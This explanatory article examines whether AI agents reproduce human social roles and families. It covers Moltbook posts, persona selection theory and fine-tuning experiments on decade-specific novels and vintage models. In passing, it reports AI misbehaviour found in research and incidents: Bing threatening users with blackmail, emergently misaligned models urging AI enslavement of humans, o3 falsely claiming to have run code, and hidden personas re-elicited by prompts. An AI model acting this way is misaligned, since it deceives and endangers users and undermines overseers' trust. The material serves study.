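# Whether AI agents trained on human text reproduce human social roles and families

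## What it means for an AI agent to reproduce a social role

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text is full of mothers, brothers, bosses and neighbours. An AI agent is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can act over many steps. Researchers have begun to put these agents in groups and ask whether the roles and families in the text reappear in the agents' behaviour.

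One case comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site that opened in January 2026, where agents post and humans may watch. An agent there posted that it had a sister. Another agent, whose owner uses it to remind his family of the five daily prayers, replied that the relation probably counts as real kinship under Islamic jurisprudence. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's selection from the site's first days, includes the exchange. Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026) reprints a different Moltbook post, which mentions an agent called Ely and "her sister on the MacBook", so in that post, at least, "sister" means an agent on another computer.

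Neither agent in the exchange has parents. Both used family vocabulary fluently, and one applied a body of family law to a case that its jurists never had in mind. The posts don't show whether the first agent has ever done anything that a sister does.

### From text to agent

A model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it learns to predict how documents in that corpus continue. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

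Language models learn to predict human writing, and a good deal of that writing is about what people want from one another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a base model completed. Linda hopes that her ex-colleague David will recommend her for a senior job, but David wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like that, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and have some idea of what one former colleague can fairly ask of another, which is a small part of a social role. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can produce in this way, whether human or artificial, "personas".

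A base model can serve as a crude assistant if a developer lays the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and has the model fill in the assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the model so that those lines come closer to what the developer prefers. Marks and colleagues defend the theory that post-training refines one of the many characters the model learned in pretraining, and that this character stays human-like. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

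To turn the assistant into an agent, someone wraps it in software. OpenClaw, the open-source program behind most of the agents on Moltbook, does much of this with plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the program loads these files into the prompt at the start of each session. One is a persona prompt, text that sets out who the model is to be, including its tone. Another describes the user, and others hold operating instructions and long-term memory. The agent "remembers" yesterday because yesterday's notes are in its files. Built-in tools let it edit files and run commands, and by default a timer prompts it every thirty minutes, so it can act without a user typing anything. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a university group that runs several of these agents, calls the whole arrangement a "scaffold".

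When several agents share a forum or a simulated town, each agent's output becomes part of what the others read. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, argue that complex social behaviour rarely comes from the model alone. Their examples include bargaining, deception and a Valentine's Day party that agents organised in a virtual village. They compare the model to the brain, which makes action possible but does not determine what the action will be.

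### Roles, norms, kin and households

A social role is a position, such as mother or foreman, to which other people attach expected conduct. A mother's child expects things of her, and so do the child's school, doctor and grandparents. Their expectations differ, and they notice when she falls short. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that a group backs with approval and disapproval. A role is largely a set of norms that apply to whoever holds the position.

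Prompts can contain both roles and norms. OpenClaw's default persona file, the *SOUL.md template*, gives the agent a role with the line "Remember you're a guest". OpenClaw's default instructions, *AGENTS.md*, include a norm in the observation that humans in group chats do not respond to every message, with advice to do the same. An agent that then behaves like a considerate guest is following its prompt.

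Kinship is the set of relations that a society counts as family ties, through descent, marriage, adoption and sometimes other means. Anthropologists disagree about what kinship is based on. In an older view, it is based on blood or some accepted substitute for blood. In a later view, it is based on nurture, meaning who fed, raised and looked after whom. The disagreement matters for AI agents because no two of them share blood. The word "sister" on Moltbook can only be a figure of speech if kinship is based on blood, but it could in principle mean more if kinship is based on nurture and one agent did for another the sort of thing that kin do.

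Families and households are different. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Families and Households Glossary* defines a family as people related by birth, marriage or adoption. The encyclopedia entry *Household Composition* reproduces the United Nations definition of a household as one or more people who share a residence and make common provision for food and other essentials. A household can therefore include an unrelated lodger who eats with the family, and it excludes a married daughter who lives abroad, although she is still family. The Population Reference Bureau adds that some households contain no family. The difference matters in experiments with AI agents because placing two agents in the same simulated house makes them housemates but does not by itself make them relatives.

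Human families do several jobs. They pair adults, and most births follow from such pairings. They care for people who cannot care for themselves, above all infants, who need years of care, but also the sick and the old. They determine who inherits property and standing. Family members usually live together, which makes it easier to give care and share costs, and in many historical populations the household was also an economic unit.

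By default an agent has none of these needs. A user creates one by installing software. It has no infancy and can write in several languages from its first minute. When its owner deletes it, any files worth keeping can be copied to another agent. Its closest equivalent to a dependant's weakness is perhaps the loss of memory between sessions, which a text file can partly remedy. A family among agents therefore requires a kind of explanation that a human family does not. Either the form of the family has appeared without the needs it serves, or the designers of a simulation have reintroduced those needs by giving their agents hunger, age or children.

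### Three senses of "reproduce"

An AI agent might reproduce a social role, such as that of a mother whose four-year-old wakes at night with a fever, by describing it, by playing it because someone assigned it, or by taking it up without being asked.

Describing a role is the least demanding way to reproduce it. A user asks what a mother does when her child is ill at night, and the model writes that she takes the child's temperature, gives him something to drink, sits up with him and calls the doctor if the fever rises. Researchers can compare that answer with what surveys, time-use diaries and observation show about mothers. They need to specify a population, because mothers in Lagos in 2020 and mothers in Leeds in 1890 had different habits and medical care. They also need to establish whether the answer describes what mothers do or what people think mothers ought to do. Published text may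 well be a better record of the ideal than of the practice.

The prompt or the rules of the simulation can also assign an agent the role of mother. For example, the prompt may state that the agent is Maria and that Leo, aged four, is her son. The experimenter then observes over many steps whether Maria gets up when Leo's temperature rises, and whether she still does so on the tenth night or when her employer wants a report by morning. A careful experimenter would add a matching run in which Maria is only Leo's neighbour, since a helpful assistant may look after any sick child who appears in its prompt. If the prompt orders Maria to care for her son, her care shows that the agent follows instructions. If the prompt states only that Leo is her son, and the agent still stays up with him and hands in the report late, then the content of the role came from somewhere other than the prompt.

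An unassigned role, which an agent comes to fill although neither the prompt nor the rules gave it one, is much harder to establish. Suppose a simulation assigns no agent the role of mother. New agents arrive with few resources and fail without help, so the rules create a need for care but do not settle who will provide it. One established agent begins to feed a particular newcomer and keeps doing so. Before calling this mothering, an observer would want to read every prompt in full to check for family words or an assigned duty of care. The record of actions would have to show that the help was lasting and that the agent favored this newcomer over others. Because a role consists partly of other people's expectations, the other agents' conduct counts too. They might bring the newcomer to its usual carer when it falls ill, or reproach the carer for staying away. All of this would have to recur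 when the experimenter ran the simulation again. Whether the agent uses the word "mother" matters little, since an agent can provide this care without using the word, and can also use the word without providing care.

The sister post shows only that an agent used the word. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a second essay by the same blogger, offers a further test, which is to look for real causes and real effects. A real cause would be another agent that stands in some particular relation to this one, such as having the same owner. A real effect would be a difference in how the first agent behaves away from the forum, such as sharing files with that agent or helping it before strangers.

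The essay also calls into question the distinction between playing a role and having one. On one view of language models, all their behaviour is pretence, including the helpful assistant's, yet the pretended answer to a question about pasta is a usable recipe. The essay imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair so faithfully that he raises a horde, defeats the police and takes over the town. It is hard to say what he still lacks as a warlord. This is a good argument against asking whether an agent is sincere. It is weaker against the distinction between assigned and unassigned roles, which depends on what the prompt and the rules contain, and anyone with the files can check those. Marks and colleagues give a further reason to care who asked for a performance, which is that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while the same child praised for playing a bully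 in a school play learns to act.

### Four sources of a role

When an agent acts out a social role, the role may have come from the human text it was trained on, from post-training, from the prompt, or from interaction with other agents. Any of these could plausibly explain the sister post.

Training text is an obvious possible source of an agent's social roles. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies AI, told Fortune (2026) that models have been trained on Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. If people on forums talk about their sisters, the agent will too. We can call this recall, meaning that the model produces a social pattern because the pattern was in its training text, whether or not the interaction would have caused it.

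Post-training could have contributed too. Anthropic trains its Claude models to respond warmly and with empathy, according to its paper *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory that Marks and colleagues set out. A warm character may describe a second installation as its sister, while a drier one would simply report the installation. But the influence of post-training is difficult to separate from that of the pretraining text. Claude models sometimes write of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and Marks and colleagues trace such slips to the human characters in that text.

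The prompt can also encourage an agent to adopt family roles. In the default instructions that OpenClaw published in mid-2026, the agent's folder is "home", its first-run file is a "birth certificate" and its owner is "your human". The wording in January may have differed, but an agent given terms like these needs little further encouragement to say it has a sister. The owner may also have encouraged it. Astral Codex Ten points out that owners' instructions on Moltbook probably range from "post about whatever you want" to a text for the agent to post word for word, and that any especially interesting post could be a human's idea.

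The reply made interaction a factor too. After another agent called the relation genuine kinship, the first agent had a reason in its context to keep talking about a sister. The replying agent's owner had given it the task of sending prayer reminders, and it began to offer opinions in the manner of a Muslim jurist. Astral Codex Ten interprets this as the task putting the agent into an Islamic frame of mind, at least until its context changed. If so, the role had two sources, since the prompt about prayer times elicited it and the training corpus supplied its content.

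These sources also become harder to tell apart over time. Suppose the first agent writes "I have a sister" in its memory file after the exchange. OpenClaw loads that file at the next session, so a claim that came from interaction is now part of the prompt. An observer who reads the prompt a week later may conclude that the owner wrote it.

A single post is even weaker evidence because people share the posts they find striking. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Moltbook's own count passed 1.6 million agents after one week. Among that many agents, a few would claim relatives even if the tendency to do so were very slight.

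To separate the effects of these sources, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. They can train a model on different text, compare a base model with its post-trained version, remove the family words from a prompt, or run the same agent alone and with other agents. Because the sources interact, their effects can't be divided into shares that add up to 100 per cent. The prompt "You are Leo's mother" has an effect only because the model learned what "mother" means from its training text, and what it learned may not affect its behaviour until a prompt or another agent makes it relevant. An experiment can measure how much the agent's behaviour changes when one source changes, but the result may differ for another model or prompt.

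## How predicting human text teaches a model social roles

Everything a base model learns about social roles, such as mother or foreman, comes from predicting text. In pretraining, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the network so that it would have given a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

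### Guessing who is speaking

Suppose a text message begins "Glad you landed safely, call me tonight" and the model has to predict the rest. A parent might well add "love you". A colleague almost certainly won't. The message doesn't name its sender, so the best a predictor can do is weigh the possible senders and average what each would write:

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation and k is a possible speaker. P(k | x) is the probability that speaker k wrote x, and P(y | x, k) is the probability that k would continue with y. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) writes the sum as an integral over speakers' emotions, beliefs and goals, because people don't fall into a small number of types.

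Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sender of a message is a parent with probability 0.6 and a colleague with probability 0.4. Parents end such a message with "love you" 30 per cent of the time and colleagues 1 per cent. The model should then give the phrase a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01, which is 0.184. Now suppose the message also includes "did you eat something?", which a parent is 20 times as likely to write as a colleague. The odds in favour of the parent rise from 1.5 to 1 to 30 to 1, so the parent's probability becomes 30/31, or 0.968. If the question doesn't change how often each kind of sender ends with "love you", the probability of the phrase rises to about 0.29.

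Training favours a model that makes this adjustment. Pretraining scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next, and a lower score is better. If we score only whether "love you" follows, a model that ignored the question about food and kept its probability at 0.184 would average about 0.64 on such messages, while a model that used the question would average about 0.60. The gain is small, but almost everything people write contains clues about the speaker.

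A network could get the same gain by linking "did you eat something?" directly to "love you", without representing a parent. But linking each of a thousand clues directly to each of a thousand typical phrases would take a million links, while linking them through a representation of the speaker would take about two thousand. This is a reason to expect networks to represent the speaker, though it doesn't prove that they do.

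Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea with a toy encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes a different set, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. A simple linear classifier could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of a new article. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network had therefore learned to represent the kinds of author without labels, and this representation affected what it wrote.

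To predict dialogue and fiction, a model must keep track of more than one speaker's identity, because the next line of a dialogue usually belongs to the other person. After predicting a mother's question, the model must predict her son's answer, so it encounters both sides of the relationship. Novelists also describe what happens when people fail in a role, such as how neighbours talk about a father who drinks. Such passages show both the duty and the reproach for neglecting it.

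Andreas gives examples from a GPT-3 model. In one story, Syd eats a colleague's lunch from the work freezer and replaces it with food from the vending machine so that the colleague won't notice. The story makes sense only to someone who knows whose lunch it is and what colleagues think of people who take it. In another example, the model was given the opening "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" and continued that it had been her favourite food and that she had always made it for the narrator in childhood. The mother is recognisable as a mother, who cooks for her child and whose child misses her cooking, but the narrator contradicts the opening sentence. A model can evidently reproduce the content of a role without keeping the speaker's account consistent.

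The mixture formula describes how the network behaves, so the network need not hold a list of speakers or multiply any probabilities. *R²A* (2026) likewise splits an agent's conduct into selecting a persona and acting it out, and treats these as two functions that do not require separate modules.

Models also make mistakes when guessing relationships. *Dyship* (2026), a paper on recognising relationships from the sound of speech, describes FriendBench, a test in which 26 models used 20-second excerpts to judge how familiar two speakers were with each other. The models tended to answer "strangers", while human judges were more balanced. Audio gave better results than transcripts alone, which suggests that transcripts leave out some of the signs that two people are friends.

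### Persons, positions and the people who write

A speaker in the formula is a person in a situation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that someone can write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same persona. That writer has one persona but two roles, employee and friend. To predict what she writes at work, a model has to learn both her own habits and the norms that apply to anyone who works in an office. The norms matter for social roles because they carry over to people who are not in the model's training data.

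The corpus also determines how much each speaker influences the model. A parent who posts on forums every evening has more influence than one who never writes anything down. Kang and colleagues show that a model that minimises its prediction error moves towards the distribution of human continuations in its corpus, which matches how people in general write only if the corpus is representative. They warn that the corpus reflects the demographics and habits of the web.

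Text is also an incomplete record of conduct. Kang and colleagues point out that a corpus doesn't directly record what its writers did, only what they said they did or intended to do. Because people often don't do what they intend, the researchers recommend asking a simulated person what she has just done rather than what she will do. This advice is relevant to simulating parents. A model trained on many parents' resolutions to be more patient with their children learns what parents intend, but may learn much less about how they behave.

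Post-training then moves the model away from the mixture, because developers want one consistent voice. Kang and colleagues compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of English conversation, asking each to write the human's next turn. For three of the collections, they measured how similar the models' turns were to the human ones, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower.

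In one example, a base model and a post-trained model each played a customer planning a trip, with a private list of ten wishes. When the travel assistant opened by asking how the customer was doing, the real customer and the base model both said they were fine, while the post-trained model replied that it was in town for the day and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Over whole conversations, post-trained models voiced an average of 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Some of that gap comes from counting, since the post-trained models repeated the wording of their list, which made their wishes easier for the annotating program to detect. Even so, they played the customer as if the list were a set of instructions. None of the models compared had more than 24 billion parameters, and the base models sometimes went off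 topic.

### One character among many

If a base model can continue anyone's text, it isn't obvious who is speaking when a person talks to an assistant. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus proposed an answer that distinguishes the network from the characters it produces. Janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks but are neither, and have no goals for them. Similarly, janus argued, a network trained only to predict can produce a character with any goal without sharing that goal, and would as readily produce the character's enemy or a scene in which the character fails.

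Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the model to a player of twenty questions who never picks an object. Each answer the model gives fits its earlier ones, and when it has to reveal the object, it names one that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object. They think of characters in the same way. When a model plays a mother, whether she has a second child is open until the text determines it, and two runs from the same opening may differ.

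Shanahan and colleagues also explain how a model might fall into a role that its developers never intended. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and told others that it loved them. Stories about love triangles and rogue computers are common in the training text, so when a conversation begins to resemble one, the model is likely to continue it as the matching character. The users' own messages are part of that conversation, so they help produce the role even if no one explicitly assigns it.

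In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built on this work with the persona selection model, the theory that post-training refines one of the characters learned in pretraining. They call that character "the Assistant". They add the prediction that when training reinforces a reply to a prompt, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would give that reply. In the mixture formula, a training example acts somewhat like the question about food. It raises the weight of the speakers who would have written it, but the change lasts beyond the one conversation.

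On this account, the Assistant inherits much that no developer chose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes it as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which bring those speakers' values with them. In the discussion of *the void* (2025), an essay about the origins of the assistant character, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that people specified a few of the character's traits and the models filled in the rest. If that is right, an agent can acquire parts of a social role because the instructions didn't cover them.

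Some assistants do fill the gaps with human details. Claude, for instance, wrote "our ancestors" in an answer about why humans crave sugar. Marks and colleagues also report that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It even claimed to have miscopied a number by hand when the screen wrapped the digits onto a second line. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described its outfit as "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Its operators had made it a shopkeeper, and it seems to have added the outfit to fit that role.

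Such slips plausibly come from the human characters in the corpus, since a developer has little reason to train a model to make them. But the slips are anecdotes, and they are stronger evidence that models reproduce human self-descriptions than that a stable, human-like character governs what an agent does. Experiments on training are a better test of the second claim.

### What narrow training changes

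In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each, a user asked for help and the reply contained code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but in conversations unrelated to code it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave harmful advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

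The control experiments make the result relevant to roles. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The insecure code was identical whether or not the user had asked for it, but the kind of person who would write it was different. Someone who supplies a bad example on request is helping a teacher, while someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is either careless or hostile. Betley, Warncke and colleagues conclude that the assistant's perceived intent, not just the content of the messages, leads to the change.

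The effect also appeared in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on a quirk of post-training. The numbers for that model are less reliable because it answered every question with code after training, and it is hard to judge whether a program that displays the words "join my cult" shows misalignment or is just insecure code.

*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, gives a milder example. A model trained to give outdated names for bird species began to respond as if it were the nineteenth century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Old bird names are evidence of when a writer lived, and the model generalized from them to other features of the period. It would be useful to know whether it also adopted that century's ideas about husbands and wives.

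Explanations of this kind are easy to produce once the result is known. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed polite, a defender of the persona theory could have said that it had merely become a worse programmer, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The result with bird names is harder to explain away, because few living people use those names. Still, Betley, Cocola and colleagues themselves distinguish their post hoc explanation from being able to predict what a new set of training data will do.

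The theory suggests a remedy that works up to a point. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer suggests that the character is bad. Anthropic reports that a model that had learned to cheat, and had also come to desire world domination, lost that desire when the training prompts asked it to cheat. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" showed no emergent misalignment under ordinary prompts.

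However, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad character back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested models whose training could lead them to identify as Adolf Hitler. The researchers inoculated some of these models with an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known twentieth-century person might. With no system prompt, none of the inoculated models identified as Hitler, and 2 per cent of their answers were misaligned, compared with 11 per cent without inoculation. When given the inoculation prompt again, they identified as Hitler 90 per cent of the time. Some other prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13 per cent.

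Inoculation, then, seems to tie a character to a context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (November 2026) supports that reading. The prompts that most strongly revived the suppressed behaviour put the network into an internal state close to the one produced by the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicted the revival better than similarity in wording did. So a role can be missing from every ordinary conversation with an agent and still be available when the right situation arises.

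### Shared features inside the network

If the Assistant is one of the characters a model learned from text, the network should represent it with the same internal features it uses for people in stories. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many components. Each component is active only occasionally and often has a recognisable meaning. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a component to see how that changes what the model writes, which is called steering.

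Marks and colleagues collect several results that link a model's behavior to what it learned from human text. When researchers strengthen components that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in that text, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic. In GPT-4o, a component that controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Another study found a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to being the Assistant, and emotional conversations can push a model away from it. The same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This suggests that the Assistant began as something close to a social role, that of a helpful professional.

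Later in 2026, two papers added to this evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual features in four open models, which made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for the texts that best matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This comes close to tracing a role back to its source text, and the method is not limited to villains. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found emotions as easy to read from the internal states of base models as from those of post-trained ones, so pretraining must have put that information there.

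Some post-trained models, unlike base models, can pick out text they wrote earlier. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets this as recognition of the Assistant, the character that post-training mainly shapes. On this reading, whatever self the model has would be that character.

One reason for caution, noted by Marks and colleagues, is that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers will overcount them. Post-trained models also contain some new features, under 1 per cent in one comparison, which often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours a persona explanation, but reviews the competing accounts and finds that one prominent character theory rests on correlational evidence, with no steering experiments. Two other accounts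 do not involve personas.

### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether understanding the Assistant character would be enough to predict everything an AI assistant does. One extreme view compares the network to a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing a mask. In this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine that runs the Assistant, and any goals belong to the character.

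An intermediate possibility is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a liar, or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user would be deceived even though that character was answering honestly. The network might also follow a story rather than a character, so that a helpful assistant turns bad because such characters do in novels. In a simulated family, a quarrel between agents might then owe more to the plots of family novels than to either agent's character.

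One experiment counts against the purest version of the simulation engine. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which the user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, and it showed similar preferences in many variants of the experiment. The base model stayed near even odds. A neutral simulator would also favour neither side, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. The preference could be a goal of the network itself, or the Assistant's preferences could be affecting how the model writes other characters. The experiment doesn't show which.

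Two other papers question how much persona selection can explain. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) observes that the theory doesn't predict how coherent a newly trained persona will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports damage that seems to go beyond selecting a bad character. Models trained on harmful data gave more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character, and the same character's answers to a repeated question varied more. In Qwen3-235B, the internal representations of characters came to differ along fewer dimensions. Such a model has become worse at keeping characters distinct, which would be a serious defect in an agent that had to play a patient mother one day and her impatient sister the next.

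The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select for human concepts such as "helpful" fairly easily, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. Marks and colleagues share part of that doubt. Networks that learned chess and Go without human examples pursue a goal without having a human character. More post-training also gives models more opportunity to learn behaviour that no persona in the corpus would show. Marks and colleagues had the impression that the theory predicted behaviour no worse after post-training grew substantially in 2025, and they consider it plausible both that this will continue and that it won't. They also mention an influence that favours the theory, which is that each new corpus contains more writing about earlier assistants, so a later model can learn the role of an AI assistant from text, much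 as it learned the role of a mother.

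## Experiments that change the training text

Features inside a network suggest that a model's characters come from its training text, but they can't show what would have happened with different text. Testing that requires changing the text, keeping the rest of the training as similar as possible, and asking the resulting models the same questions. Pretraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often either fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on text they choose, or train a much smaller model from scratch.

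### Novels from one decade

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, sorted 593 novels that were bestsellers between 1950 and 2019 by decade, with 64 to 97 books in each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B for each decade, which gave them 21 models. To check that the novels had affected the models' output, they had models complete sentences about, for example, a typical day in a major city in the 1950s, and counted how many of the names in the answers also occurred in that decade's novels. For Llama, the share rose from 0.4 per cent before fine-tuning to 23 per cent afterwards.

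The main prompts are unfinished sentences about who fills a role. One begins "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". In another, the speaker goes out to work while "the house is cleaned and maintained by" someone. Each model completed each prompt 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the completions by the gender of the person in them. In a trial, GPT-4 sorted 46 of 50 completions correctly.

Averaged over the seven decades, 35 per cent of Llama's answers had a woman looking after the house and 7 per cent had a man. More than half fitted no gender category. The 35 per cent is weaker evidence about wives than it seems, because one answer counted as "woman" described a paid cleaner unrelated to the speaker, "a young woman who comes in once a week" from an agency. A wife and a cleaner may do the same housework, but different people expect it of them for different reasons, and the prompt doesn't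 distinguish between the two roles.

The prompts about a chief executive and about a woman's fiancé produced clearer trends. These are Llama's answers, as percentages of 50:

| Novels from | Chief executive is a woman | Chief executive is a man | Woman is engaged to a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8 | 60 | 2 |
| 1960s | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 1970s | 8 | 62 | 0 |
| 1980s | 4 | 62 | 0 |
| 1990s | 12 | 36 | 6 |
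| 2000s | 12 | 36 | 10 |
| 2010s | 22 | 42 | 12 |

The rise in women chief executives from 8 to 22 per cent is a rise from 4 answers to 11. The standard error of a difference between two proportions, each from n answers, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

With p₁ = 0.08, p₂ = 0.22 and n = 50, the standard error of the difference is 0.070. The difference of 0.14 is therefore two standard errors, which is roughly the conventional threshold for treating a difference as more than chance. Madhusudan and colleagues also point to the 1990s, when the share rose from 4 to 12 per cent (from 2 answers to 6), and suggest a link with third-wave feminism. The standard error here is 0.054, so the rise is only 1.5 standard errors. With six pairs of neighbouring decades to choose from, one jump of that size could easily occur by chance.

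Grouping the decades gives firmer results. In the four models for the 1950s to the 1980s, 12 of 200 chief executives were women, compared with 23 of 150 in the three later models, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. Male chief executives fell from 117 of 200 to 57 of 150, a difference of 3.9 standard errors, and engagements between women rose from 1 in 200 to 14 in 150. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the numbers makes the trend look somewhat stronger than it is, but some trend seems real.

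Those calculations allow only for chance in the 50 answers, not in the training. Each decade has one fine-tuned copy of Llama, and a second copy trained on other bestsellers from the same years might have answered differently.

The starting model also matters about as much as the decade. Averaged over all decades, the chief executive was a woman in 10 per cent of Llama's answers, 22 per cent of Mixtral's and 26 per cent of Gemini's. Madhusudan and colleagues note that all three models made most nurses women and most chief executives men, and conclude that the bias comes mainly from the books. But the 16-point gap between Llama and Gemini is wider than the gap between Llama's 1950s and 2010s results.

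When Madhusudan and colleagues applied an older word-association method to the 1950s novels, they found that the term "CEO" didn't appear in them. A fine-tuned model can still answer a question about CEOs, which they consider an advantage. But it can do so only by combining the novels with what it learned before fine-tuning.

Llama may put a man in charge of the company because fine-tuning on the novels led it to write as if it were the 1950s, and its pretraining text contained plenty about who ran companies then. The model that learned outdated bird names and then cited the telegraph as a recent invention suggests this explanation. The bird names indicated only a period, and the telegraph came from pretraining. A novel in which people send telegrams and wear hats to the office also indicates a period. A useful control would be a copy fine-tuned on 1950s text with hardly any people in it,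 such as repair manuals. If that copy also made its chief executives men, the novels' treatment of women would not be the cause.

### Models trained only on old text

Vintage models are trained from scratch on old text, so they have no modern pretraining. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026) used one of the largest, Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM almost entirely on digitised library books, with small additions such as parliamentary debates and Old Bailey trial records. Kocur (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) trained Polish models, mainly on newspapers and magazines. Liu (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) did the same for classical Chinese, with a corpus weighted towards official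 histories, commentaries on the classics and religious scriptures.

| Model | Language | Period of the text | Amount of text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | English | to 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words | 47, 107 and 349 million |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | before 1840 | 1.28 billion characters | 983 million |

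It is hard to keep later text out of the training data. Liu at first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting model explained an early term for the train as "what is now called a train". Liu rebuilt the corpus, but one medical classic in it still contains 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie's developers also found traces of later events in it, including Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie can name the US president in 1936.

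Liu also ran a small experiment that changed little except the training text. It compared a model trained on text from before 1840 with a model of the same size trained on the same text plus some later books and the court records of later reigns, which added 2.7 per cent. Liu tested both on a chronicle of the Qing dynasty, compiled in the twentieth century, that was in neither model's training text. Liu measured how improbable the entries were under each model and divided by the same measure for a modern model, to correct for entries that are hard to predict in general. For the first model, this ratio was 33 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For the second, it was 16 per cent higher. The two models' results were nearly identical for every decade up to the 1810s and separated in the 1820s, where the added records begin.

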